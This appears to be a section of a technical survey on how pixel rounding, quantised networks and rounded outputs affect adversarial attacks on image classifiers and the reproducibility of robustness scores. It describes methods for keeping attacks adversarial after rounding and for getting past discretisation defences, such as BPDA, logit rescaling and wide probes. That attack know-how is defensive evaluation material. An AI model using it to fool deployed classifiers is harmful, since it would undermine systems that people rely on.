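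They also explain why earlier work could ignore rounding. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves each value by 25.5 levels, so a rounding error of at most half a level rarely affects whether the attack succeeds. Their own attacks made much smaller changes, so rounding was more likely to matter.

Storing images in 8 bits does not protect a network, because very small changes can still fool it when pixel values are limited to whole levels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner report that they could give an image any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages support this for the easiest wrong class, where the largest change to any value averaged 0.004, or one level. For the least likely class, the average was 0.01, or about two and a half levels.

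### The size of the rounding error

If the attack has changed each value by several levels, the fractional part is about equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The rounding error q is therefore spread evenly between −½ and ½, and the mean of q² is 1/12. For an image with n values, the squared errors add up to about n/12, so the Euclidean size of the whole rounding error is about √(n/12) levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the error is about √(3,072/12) = √256 = 16 levels. Dividing by 255 gives 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1.

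The last column of the table gives the average Euclidean change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to reach the easiest wrong class.

| Image | Values | Rounding error in levels | Same on a 0–1 scale | Change needed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 8 | 0.032 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 112 | 0.44 | – |
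| ImageNet, 299 × 299 colour | 268,203 | 150 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Common Euclidean budgets are 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is eight times the rounding error, and 3.0 on ImageNet, which is about seven times the rounding error at 224 × 224. But an attack that searches for the smallest successful change may use far less than the budget. On the 299 × 299 images, the attack needed a change only about half as large as the rounding error given by the formula.

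The formula no longer applies at that size. If the attack has moved a value by less than half a level, rounding returns it to where it started. The rounding error is then smaller than the formula predicts, but it harms the attack more because it cancels the change. To find where this begins, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, modelled the perturbation as a vector of fixed length pointing in a random direction and calculated its expected length after rounding. For 299 × 299 images, rounding shortens the perturbation if its mean squared change is below about 0.08 squared levels per value, and lengthens it otherwise. Since 0.08 is nearly 1/12, the rounding errors in the table also serve as rough thresholds, so a perturbation smaller than the listed error will tend to shrink.

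A change with a Euclidean size of 0.32 on a 299 × 299 image equals 82 levels spread over 268,203 values, or a typical change of 0.16 levels per value. If the changes follow a bell curve, only about 400 values move by more than half a level. Rounding returns all the others to their original values and reduces the Euclidean size from 0.32 to about 0.08. Real perturbations do not point in random directions, and one that concentrates on a few pixels will survive rounding better.

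FGSM behaves differently because it changes every value by the same amount. Rounding cancels the change if it is smaller than half a level, and increases it to exactly one level if it is between half a level and one level.

### How often rounding undoes published attacks

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, examined 35 published methods (25 attacks and 10 verifiers). They found that 34 search among real-valued inputs. The exception is the basic iterative method (BIM), a forerunner of PGD that takes steps of whole pixel levels. Five of the 34 account for rounding in some way, and the other 29 do not.

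They then ran 20 tools with default settings, mostly on 100 ImageNet images or on MNIST. For each tool, they calculated the drop in success rate after rounding as a share of the original rate. Fourteen tools lost successes. Eight of these lost more than half, including six that lost more than 70%. The median loss was 16% across all 20 tools and 55% across the 14 affected. The table covers nine of the attacks on ImageNet. A query attack uses only the network's outputs, while a gradient attack uses its internals.

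| Attack | Type | Success before rounding | Success after | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean | gradient | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| ZOO | query | 58% | 6% | 90% |
| Bandits | query | 94% | 11% | 88% |
| DeepFool | gradient | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Decision-based attack | query | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| NES-PGD | query | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| L-BFGS | gradient | 100% | 77% | 23% |
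| GenAttack | query | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| BIM | gradient | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The largest loss was 100%, for the verifier MIPVerify. It produced counterexamples for 42% of 100 MNIST images, and none of them survived rounding.

Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success after rounding, higher than in the first row, because they used a repair step, a greedy search, that the tool did not run by default. Bu and colleagues obtained a version with this search from Carlini and tested it on MNIST. The search raised the share of attacks that survived rounding from 22.89% to 99.67%, while the mean squared change rose only from 0.00457 to 0.00460.

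The MNIST result also shows that the size of the perturbation is only part of the explanation. A mean squared change of 0.00457 over 784 values is a Euclidean change of 1.9, about 60 times the rounding error, yet rounding undid more than three quarters of the attacks. This attack minimises the change, so it stops as soon as the wrong class scores as high as the right one. That leaves a margin of almost zero, which even a comparatively small error can reverse. An error unrelated to the attack should restore the correct label about half the time. The higher figure suggests that rounding also removes many small changes that were helping the attack.

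An experiment with Foolbox, a library of attacks, isolates the effect of stopping at the boundary. Rounding undid none of BIM's successes in its original implementation but 90% of them in Foolbox, with the same attack parameters. By default, the 2019 version of Foolbox followed the attack with a binary search between the original and adversarial images to find the point where the label changes. This left the image next to the boundary, with pixel values that were not whole levels.

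Moving the image further past the boundary should therefore help, and for Carlini and Wagner's attack it did. Raising the margin by which the wrong class must win increased success after rounding from 10% to 99% on ImageNet, but made the Euclidean change about twice as large. ZOO, which imitates the same attack without access to gradients, found no adversarial images with the higher margin. For NES-PGD, using a smaller budget with fixed steps of one level raised success after rounding from 53% to 73%, but increased the average number of queries per image from about 12,500 to 215,000.

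These percentages don't measure how much rounding would change a robustness score. Bu and colleagues ran the tools on different networks and caution that comparing the tools may be unfair. Most of the runs also aimed for a specific wrong label, which rounding undoes more easily than a change to any wrong label. When they limited the change to 10 levels and used another of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ImageNet, 68% of the images survived rounding if any wrong label counted, but only 24% if the label had to be a particular one. The 20 tools also exclude ordinary PGD, which is the attack most relevant to robust accuracy and keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

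*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks with and without rounding and gave a similar explanation. Rounding lowered the success rate when the changes to the image were small, most of all for iterative attacks that stop close to the decision boundary. It made almost no difference when the changes were large, especially on small images.

### Choosing the direction of rounding

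An attacker can round a value of 128.37 either down to 128 or up to 129, even though 128 is nearer. Bonnet and colleagues use this choice to keep the image adversarial. Each value has two options, so an image with n values has about 2ⁿ possible roundings, far too many to try.

Their method weighs two quantities against each other. One is the squared distance from the original image. The other is a loss L, the probability of the correct class minus that of the class towards which the attack moved the image. A negative L means that the network is fooled. If u is the perturbation and q the change made by rounding, the method looks for the q that minimises

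‖u + q‖² + λ · L(q),

where λ sets the weight of the loss. To make this tractable, they replace L(q) with its linear approximation L(0) + g · q, where g is the gradient at the attacked image. The expression then splits into a separate term for each value.

Suppose a value can be rounded to either a or a + 1 levels from the original. Rounding up adds (a + 1)² − a² = 2a + 1 to the squared distance and changes the approximate loss by g, so the method rounds up if 2a + 1 + λg ≤ 0. If the attack has raised a value by 0.3 levels, a is 0, so the method rounds it up to a whole level only if λg ≤ −1 and otherwise returns it to the original.

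At λ = 0, every value takes the option closer to the original. If the attack moved no value by a full level, this restores the original image. At a very large λ, only the sign of the gradient matters, which gives the best chance of fooling the network but a larger change. To find the smallest λ that fools the network, the method sorts the values by the λ at which they would switch and runs a binary search through the list, checking the real network at each step. On ImageNet this took one gradient and at most 18 forward passes per image.

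They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images with two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each image they recorded the smallest successful change, measured as the root-mean-square change per value, in levels. On ResNet-18, rounding to the nearest level made FGSM, its iterated version, a Euclidean form of PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack ineffective, because they needed changes of well under one level. With the new method, the attacks did almost as well as without rounding, and FGSM did better, by ten percentage points at a change of 0.4 levels. This is probably because FGSM uses a single gradient, computed at the original image, and the new method's rounding step adds a second one, computed at the attacked image.

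The adversarially trained network required much larger changes, and on that network the method matched or slightly improved on the unrounded attacks. Bonnet and colleagues show four images in detail, which they picked for their visible distortion, so they are not typical. On the ordinary ResNet-50, PGD followed by plain rounding changed these images by 0.23 to 0.33 levels, and all four got their correct labels back. The new method kept all four adversarial with changes of 0.32 to 0.51 levels. On the robust network, the changes were 7 to 12 levels, far above the rounding error of 0.29 levels per value. Plain rounding still undid three of the four attacks because, as with MNIST, the search for the smallest change had left these images at the boundary. The new method kept them adversarial with slightly smaller changes than plain rounding had produced.

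The DDN attack already rounds to the nearest level at the end of every iteration. With about 100 gradients per image, it did worse than PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack when either was followed by Bonnet and colleagues' rounding method. DDN improved when they replaced its rounding with their own at the end, and improved further when they applied theirs at every iteration, because later iterations can then correct the errors of earlier ones.

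Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, study the same problem for attacks that transfer from one network to another, where the attacker normally has to deliver an image file. Their main method rounds each value in the direction given by the gradient, much like Bonnet and colleagues' rule at a very large λ. A second method, for cases where the first fails, estimates how much each value contributes to the attack and adjusts only some of them, such as 20%. Zhu and colleagues report that, in tests with ten models and fourteen attacks, the two methods preserved attacks better than rounding to the nearest level, always rounding down or always rounding up.

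### Budgets on and off the grid

Rounding can also push a perturbation past its budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this can happen only if the budget is not a whole number of levels. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is exactly 8 levels. An original pixel value x is a whole number, so the limits x − 8 and x + 8 are too, and a value between them cannot round to one outside them.

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is 76.5 levels. A value at the edge of this budget lies exactly halfway between two levels. Rounding it towards the original gives a change of 76 levels, or 0.298, which is allowed. Rounding it away gives 77 levels, or 0.302, which is not. Many programs send ties to the nearest even number, so a pixel of 10 goes to 86.5 and then to 86, a change of 76, while a pixel of 11 goes to 87.5 and then to 88, a change of 77. Attacks based on the sign of the gradient push many values to the edge, so such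 ties are common. A last-digit difference between two machines can break a tie either way and put different levels in the two saved files. (Platforms can also disagree about images that start out as identical 8-bit files, which is a separate problem.)

Rounding shifts each pixel by at most half a level, which seldom changes the label when the adversarial perturbation is large. Bu and colleagues ran FGSM on 10,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3, and rounding reduced the success rate from 98.61% to 98.58%, a difference of three images. With a budget of 76/255, the success rate was 98.55% both before and after rounding.

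Budgets that fall between whole pixel levels matter more when they are small. *Auto-ART* shortens 8/255 to 0.031, which is 7.905 levels. A pixel changed by the full 0.031 rounds to a change of 8 levels, which exceeds the stated budget. An evaluator who strictly enforces that budget on whole levels can allow a change of only 7, an eighth less than the intended 8.

Rounding can push a perturbation over any Euclidean-norm budget, because the squared norm of an independent rounding error adds to the squared norm of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the expected rounding error of 0.063 increases a perturbation of exactly 0.5 to about √(0.5² + 0.063²) = 0.504. An attack that stops at 0.496 leaves enough room for this expected error.

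Programs that drop the fractional part instead of rounding to the nearest level make larger errors. The error is spread between 0 and 1 level instead of between −½ and ½, so its mean square is 1/3 instead of 1/12, and its Euclidean size on CIFAR-10 doubles to 32 levels. Dropping the fraction can also leave an on-grid perturbation one level short. For example, if FP32 arithmetic turns 136 levels into 135.99999, the file stores 135.

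### Scoring before or after rounding

Whether unrounded inputs should count depends partly on what the score is for. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from the 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that 88% produced real-valued arrays that were not digital images. The rules of a 2017 attack-and-defence competition let attackers choose the exact 32-bit values that entered the network. Bonnet and colleagues object that an attacker with a private copy of a classifier still has to send the real classifier an image file. They add that checking whether the input consists of whole-number pixel levels would be the simplest defence against most published attacks.

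The objection is convincing for a service that accepts uploaded photographs. It is less convincing if the aim is to study the network as a mathematical function, and the usual definition of robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget, not just those made of whole pixel levels. Valid images are a subset of the inputs within the budget, so true robust accuracy is at least as high on valid images as on all inputs. A score from unrounded attacks is therefore not a strict upper bound on robustness to image files, since some successful attacks may not correspond to any valid image.

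Rounding the images and counting every attack undone by rounding as a failure can overstate robustness, because another valid image within the budget may still fool the network. Bu and colleagues built a query attack that searches only among whole pixel levels. With a limit of 10 levels, it succeeded on 99% of their 100 ImageNet images when any wrong label counted and on 96% when the label had to be a particular one. Carlini and Wagner's attack, after plain rounding, succeeded on 68% and 24% of the same images. Most of its failures came from rounding rather than the network's robustness. A fair score for valid images needs either an attack that searches only among whole levels or a repair step before the final count.

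For robust accuracy at 8/255, plain rounding will probably matter much less than it did for most of the tools that Bu and colleagues tried, because the budget is a whole number of pixel levels and AutoAttack's scores rarely depend on FAB, which stops at the decision boundary. Measuring the effect would take one extra forward pass per image, on the rounded final input. The definition of robust accuracy does not specify whether inputs are rounded, so an evaluator has to check for a rounding step in the version of the benchmark's code that produced the score.

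File format also matters for replays. Zhu and colleagues list the common ones. PNG stores 8-bit or 16-bit whole numbers without further loss. JPEG typically stores 8-bit values and also compresses the image, which changes it again. TIFF and OpenEXR can hold floating-point values, though few people in machine learning use them for this. Saving the raw FP32 arrays avoids the problem and takes little space for small images. For example, 10,000 CIFAR-10 inputs take up 123 megabytes, compared with 31 megabytes at 8 bits per value.

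## Models that round their inputs or outputs to a fixed grid

Some models round their input pixels, the values passed between their layers or their output scores every time they run, whereas saving an adversarial image as an 8-bit file rounds it only once, after the attack has finished. An attack on such a model has to account for the rounding while it searches for an adversarial image. A gradient attack that ignores the rounding can fail completely, which leaves the robustness score far too high.

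### Why gradient attacks stall on a staircase

A function that rounds to a grid with step s is constant within each cell (the interval of inputs that round to the same value) and jumps by s at the edge between two cells. Its derivative is zero within each cell and undefined at the edges. The chain rule multiplies the rest of the network's gradient by this zero, so the gradient with respect to the whole image is zero too. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never leaves its random starting point. The resulting score measures only accuracy under random noise.

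A rounding function has a zero gradient even in exact arithmetic, unlike a saturated loss, so rescaling the logits, switching to FP64 or changing the loss function doesn't help.

Athalye and co-authors published the usual remedy in 2018 as backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real model forward, including the rounding. On the way back, it replaces the staircase's derivative with that of a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity, g(x) = x, which has a slope of 1. In code, this is often written as

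y = x + stop_gradient[Q(x) − x],

where Q is the rounding function and stop_gradient makes the software treat the bracket as a constant. The value of y is Q(x), but its derivative is 1. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, use this form, called a straight-through estimator, for networks that round their internal values.

A model might turn pixel values from 0 to 63 into 32 and values from 64 to 127 into 96. If the attack raises a value of 60 in steps of two levels, the first step, to 62, doesn't change the model's output. The substitute gradient still gives a direction, so the second step raises the value to 64, and the network receives 96 instead of 32.

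Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a substitute that looks more like the staircase. For grid values c₁ to c_k, it is the weighted average

g(x) = Σ c_t · e^(−α|x − c_t|) / Σ e^(−α|x − c_t|).

As α grows, g approaches the staircase. In exact arithmetic, attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, such as PGD, take the same steps with g as with the identity, provided that both use the network's gradient at the rounded image. This is because g always rises with x, so its slope is positive, and multiplying by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged. In finite precision, a very large α makes the slope of g round to zero near each grid value, which brings the original problem back.

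### Input discretisation as a defence

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced each colour value from 256 levels to 4 and trained networks on the result. They argued that a coarser input space leaves less room for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 82%. Under attack, it was still about 79% at budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255, without any adversarial training. With adversarial training, they reported these accuracies, in per cent:

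| Input | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits (4 levels) | 83.1 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 43.9 |
| 8 bits (256 levels) | 84.3 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 45.5 |

The best CIFAR-10 model in *Auto-ART* reaches only 70.69% at 8/255. But Panda and colleagues used only single-step FGSM, and they say that resisting multi-step attacks would require adversarial training.

Accuracy was the same at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 but fell by nearly half at 32/255, which is also suspicious. Each cell is 64 levels wide, and its rounded value lies in the middle, 32 levels from either edge. If the attack started from images that were already rounded, the model would round away a change of 8 or 16 levels because it stays within the cell, but a change of 32 levels would just reach the edge. The scores fit this explanation well, though it is only an inference. If it is correct, the attacks at the two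 smaller budgets hardly tested the model.

An attack that starts from the original photograph is not confined in this way. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 levels moves one value in eight across a rounding boundary (ignoring the ends of the colour scale), and each of those values then changes by 64 levels. The average change is still 64/8 = 8 levels, but the root-mean-square change rises from 8 to about 23. Rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels without making it smaller on average.

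Chen and colleagues tested colour reduction against the BPDA attack, using 40 steps on CIFAR-10. Colour reduction did not substantially improve robustness on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet, but reducing MNIST images to two levels helped a lot. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With the threshold at 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, no attack can push a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the threshold. Chen and colleagues used this to prove robustness for many digits.

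Photographs have no such gap between their colours, so a few widely spaced levels lose detail that the classifier needs, while many closely spaced levels leave a large share of pixels near a boundary between levels. Choosing the levels to suit the dataset did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested the technique rather than Panda's networks. Nobody seems to have published a retest of those networks, so the 79% has not been refuted, but it is poor evidence of robustness because it was measured only against a one-step attack.

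Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, replied that a palette chosen for each image could succeed where a fixed one fails. They proved this for an artificial version of MNIST in which each image has two colours at least w levels apart. Splitting the pixels halfway between the darkest and lightest values recovers the two original groups after any change smaller than w/4. With a fixed palette, a change of one level can mix the groups.

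On real images, they combined per-image palettes with blurring and adversarial training. Relative to adversarial training alone, this raised accuracy under Euclidean attacks from 20.15% to 38.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.09% to 52.44% on RESISC45, a set of satellite and aerial photographs. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy on RESISC45 rose from 43.89% to 53.33%.

These gains persisted under an attack built for the defence, which used BPDA with the identity as the substitute for the palette step. This substitute is crude because it ignores the attacker's influence on the palette. As a check, Feng and colleagues ran the gradient-free Square Attack on 500 images and found similar trends. They allowed it 1,000 iterations, compared with up to 5,000 queries in AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might still remove part of the gain.

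### Quantised networks

Quantising a network means storing or computing its internal numbers in a few bits. Rounding the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, puts a step function between layers. Rounding only the weights does not, because the network is still the same kind of function of its input, with slightly different weights.

Lin and colleagues quantised the activations of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using FGSM with the straight-through gradient. With 5-bit activations, the network classified 94.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.8% at full precision. But under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 30.2%, compared with 39.3% at full precision. With 2-bit activations, its accuracy under the same attack was 8.5%.

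They attribute the loss to the perturbation growing as it passes through the network. Rounding removes a change small enough to stay within its grid cell, but turns a larger one that crosses the cell's edge into a full step. When they rounded the first layer's activations to 3 bits, the gap between clean and attacked activations shrank for small perturbation budgets but widened once the budget exceeded about 3 levels. When they added a training penalty that limits this growth, quantisation helped slightly, and accuracy under attack was 51.8% at 5 bits compared with 49.1% at full precision.

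Binarised networks, whose weights can only be −1 or +1, seemed to show the opposite. Panda and colleagues called them intrinsically more robust than full-precision networks, at least for small perturbations. In *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) traced much of the apparent robustness of such networks to vanishing gradients. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies they reported under PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

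| Network | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 38.49 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.01 |

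Two checks had already pointed to gradient masking. Extra PGD steps did not strengthen the attack, and adversarial images made on a full-precision network fooled the binarised network more often than images made on the binarised network itself did.

The repair multiplies the logits by a positive factor β, as Carlini and Wagner did for defensive distillation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then β · ψ(β) · J, where ψ(β) is the softmax output minus the one-hot label and J is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels). This gradient vanishes if β is close to zero, and also if β is too large, because the loss then saturates and ψ(β) vanishes.

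Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose β. One sets β to the inverse of the mean singular value of J, so that the scaled Jacobian neither shrinks nor enlarges signals on average, and then ensures the correct class's probability is at least 0.01 below 1. The other searches for the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the image.

A fixed β can weaken the attack. On an adversarially trained full-precision network, β = 0.1 raised the measured accuracy under PGD from 48.73% to 61.27%, while the first method lowered it to 47.17%. Across the adversarially trained networks, the repair changed the score by about two points at most. A gradient-free attack doesn't always reveal the full weakness of a network. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, Square Attack left 21.45% accuracy, while the rescaled attack left 0.03%. Not all binarised networks mask their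 gradients. Ordinary PGD completely broke the ImageNet models that Gupta and Ajanthan tried, which keep their first and last layers in floating point.

### Rounded outputs and score-based attacks

Score-based attacks use only the numbers that a model returns. Many of them estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, give the estimate that ZOO uses for pixel value i:

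gᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here L is the loss, h is the probe size and eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone. A related attack, NES, makes random changes to the whole image and averages the results.

To see how rounding affects the estimate, suppose that L is simply an output with slope m and that the model rounds it to a grid with step s. The exact outputs at the two probe points differ by about 2h|m|. If this is less than s, at most one cell edge can lie between them. If the output is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, the probability of an edge between them is 2h|m|/s. The attack therefore measures a slope of

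- 0, with probability 1 − 2h|m|/s, or
- s/2h in size and with the correct sign, with probability 2h|m|/s.

The estimate is correct on average, but nearly every reading is zero when h|m| is well below s. With s = 0.001, h = 0.0001 and m = 0.1, 98% of readings are zero and the rest give a slope of 5, which is 50 times too large. Repeating a probe doesn't help, because a deterministic model returns the same value each time. If all the readings at a point are zero, the search doesn't move and gets the same zeros in the next round.

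*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) measures how much a typical probe changes a model's output probabilities. The last two columns below were not measured but calculated from the paper's averages using the formula, assuming a uniform grid from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average change per probe | Nonzero readings, 8-bit outputs | Nonzero readings, 2-bit outputs |
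|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,700 |
| MNIST | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 780 | 1 in 67,000 |
| ImageNet | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 6.7 million |

Contrary to this reasoning, Aithal and Li found that coarse outputs did not disable such attacks. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 97% of attempts with unrounded outputs and on 100% with outputs of 8, 4 or 2 bits. AutoZOOM, a later version that needs fewer queries, succeeded on 99.89% at every precision. On MNIST, ZOO succeeded on 100% of attempts and AutoZOOM on 94.5%, again at every precision.

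They argue that rounding often makes the measured difference zero when the attack uses cross-entropy, but that attacks comparing two classes still work because rounding adds no randomness. Their proof does not establish this because it reverses the sign of the rounding error. With the correct sign, the measured difference between two outputs in the same grid cell is exactly zero for either loss.

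The experiment may still be sound, because Aithal and Li do not say how they spaced the output levels. A grid that becomes finer near zero, as floating-point formats do, would preserve many small differences. A uniform 2-bit grid would turn a confident CIFAR-10 output into one 1 and nine 0s, and ZOO probably could not succeed every time with those. The result shows that storing outputs in few bits is not a reliable defence, but it does not contradict the formula for a uniform grid.

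Random noise was far more effective than rounding. Noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ reduced ZOO's success on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 20.67%, even though uniform 8-bit rounding makes errors up to 2,000 times larger. Noise changes with every query, so it can reverse the sign of a measured slope. Where the output only rises or only falls, rounding can hide the slope but not reverse it.

An attacker who knows about the grid can use wider probes. If the outputs at the two ends of a probe differ by many grid steps, rounding changes the estimated slope only slightly. In a 2026 MIT student report, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja studied an analogous case, model extraction, in which the attacker wants to copy a network's weights rather than fool it. They rounded the outputs of small networks to steps of about 5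 × 10⁻¹⁰. An existing extraction attack with tiny probes then failed in all nine trials, after succeeding in eight of nine without rounding.

Their own attack widens each probe until its ends are about 64 steps apart, which limits the rounding error in the slope to about 1.5%. It recovered usable copies with steps up to about 8 × 10⁻⁶ but mostly failed with steps of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the larger step size, a probe wide enough to span many steps also crossed kinks in the network. Adversarial attacks face a similar trade-off between rounding error and curvature, but they need only a useful direction rather than accurate weights.

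Evaluators with full access to a model can avoid the problem by attacking its outputs before rounding and scoring the result on the complete model.

### Does rounding make scores reproducible?

When two machines produce slightly different values for the same logit, rounding to a grid removes the difference only if both values fall in the same cell. If the values differ by d and each is equally likely to lie anywhere within a cell of width s, they fall in different cells with probability d/s.

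Suppose d is 10⁻⁶, s is 10⁻³ and the test covers 10,000 images with 10 logits each. Each logit then has a probability of 0.001 of still differing after rounding, so about 100 of the 100,000 logits do. Each of these now differs by a whole step of 0.001, a thousand times the original difference. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, every logit would have passed the comparison before rounding, but these 100 would fail after it.

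A coarser grid leaves fewer differences. This table is a calculation for the same example and treats the logits as independent.

| Grid step | Expected number of logits that differ | Chance that all 100,000 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 95% |

A 95% chance of identical outputs requires rounding the logits to multiples of 2, which would erase many of the differences between logits that determine the label.

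The score depends on labels, and rounding does not make those more reproducible either. Suppose the final margins of 1,000 of the 10,000 images are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If the correct class's logit changes by a between machines and its closest rival's by b, an expected 1,000 × |a − b| labels switch between right and wrong without rounding. With rounding and a fixed rule for ties, either logit can cross a rounding boundary on its own, so the expected number is 1,000 × (|a| + |b|), which is never smaller. If both logits rise by 10⁻⁶, the margin stays the same and no unrounded label changes, while the rounded version has an expected 0.002 changes. Both numbers are negligible, so at this level of deviation the score would almost certainly match without rounding.

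Rounding could have a larger effect when evaluators rerun the attack. If an attack makes 5,000 queries per image and reads two logits per query, about ten of its 10,000 readings would differ on the second machine, each by a whole step. Any of these differences could change which inputs the attack tries next.

Rounding inputs can also magnify small differences. In the four-level scheme of Panda and colleagues, a pixel value of 56 raised by the full attack budget of 8 lands on the boundary between two levels at 64. If the attack computes the sum in floating point, a last-digit error can leave it just below the boundary, and the network receives 32 instead of 96. If pixel values are evenly spread and the attack always uses the full budget, about 36 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image land on a boundary.

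### How the tie rule changes the score

Rounding logits to a fixed grid can make two of them equal but never reverses their order. On a single machine, rounding the outputs therefore changes the predicted label only when it creates a tie for the largest logit, and the effect on the score depends on how the program breaks the tie.

If the margin Δ between two logits is smaller in size than the step s, rounding takes them to the same value with probability 1 − |Δ|/s. Under the margins assumed above, 2,000 × s images have a margin that small, and on average half of them become ties, so the expected number of ties is 1,000 × s for steps up to 0.5. The model classified about half of the tied images correctly before rounding.

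The next table shows how two tie rules would change robust accuracy when evaluators replay saved inputs. Like the previous table, it is calculated from assumed margins, not measured.

| Grid step | Expected ties | Tie counts as robust | Tie counts as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | +0.005 points | −0.005 points |
| 0.01 | 10 | +0.05 points | −0.05 points |
| 0.0625 | 62 | +0.31 points | −0.31 points |
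| 0.1 | 100 | +0.50 points | −0.50 points |

A model that returns logits between 8 and 16 in bfloat16 rounds them to multiples of 0.0625. For such a model, the two rules would give scores 0.6 points apart for identical outputs.

Many programs instead choose the tied class that comes first in the list. If the classes are balanced, this rule leaves the expected total unchanged, because about as many images become right as become wrong. However, it favours classes earlier in the list. On CIFAR-10, a program using this rule always chooses aeroplane, the first class, when it is tied, and never chooses truck, the last. Reordering the classes would change which images count as robust, even though the network would be the same.

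Rerunning the attack can widen the gap between scores under the two tie rules, because the attack can exploit whichever rule applies. It only has to bring a rival class into the same cell as the correct one if ties count as broken, but it has to push the rival into a higher cell if they count as robust.

Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by computing labels from the unrounded logits, or by publishing the number of ties and the rule they used to break them. Feng and colleagues do state a rule for their fixed palettes, which assigns a pixel value exactly halfway between two colours to the lower one.

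## Changes in the order of addition on one GPU

The rounding effects described so far are identical on every run. The order of atomic additions, however, can change between runs, so one program can give different logits for the same input on the same machine. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how often this changes the predicted label. They kept the trained model and the input fixed, and some of the inputs were adversarial ones made beforehand, so their tests are replays rather than reruns.

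"Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs" reports that ignoring the order of addition can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. That figure doesn't match the paper's table, and it comes from a test in which the researchers deliberately disturbed the GPU. In ordinary repeated runs, the average score hardly changed.

### A dot product that should be zero

The first experiment uses a classifier with only two classes and one sum. It multiplies each of the 1,000 entries of an input x by a fixed weight, adds up the products and assigns the positive class if the total is at least zero. The weights are

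n = (999, −1, −1, …, −1) / √(1,000 × 999),

so the first weight is about 0.9995 and each of the other 999 is about −0.001. The total is exactly zero when the first entry of x equals the mean of the others. One fairly large product then cancels 999 small ones, and any nonzero result is rounding error.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues drew random inputs that satisfy this condition and summed the products in many different orders. The results ranged from about −3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹. They then ran the same sum 1,000 times on a real GPU with one fixed input and let the hardware determine the order. These results stayed within about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹, less than a third of the simulated range.

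The range is probably narrower mainly because a GPU doesn't add terms in a random order. It starts groups of threads in a similar sequence each time, so some orders are common and others may never occur. In many parallel sums, each group also first adds its own terms in a fixed order, so only the order of adding the group totals varies. A thousand runs can also easily miss a rare order.

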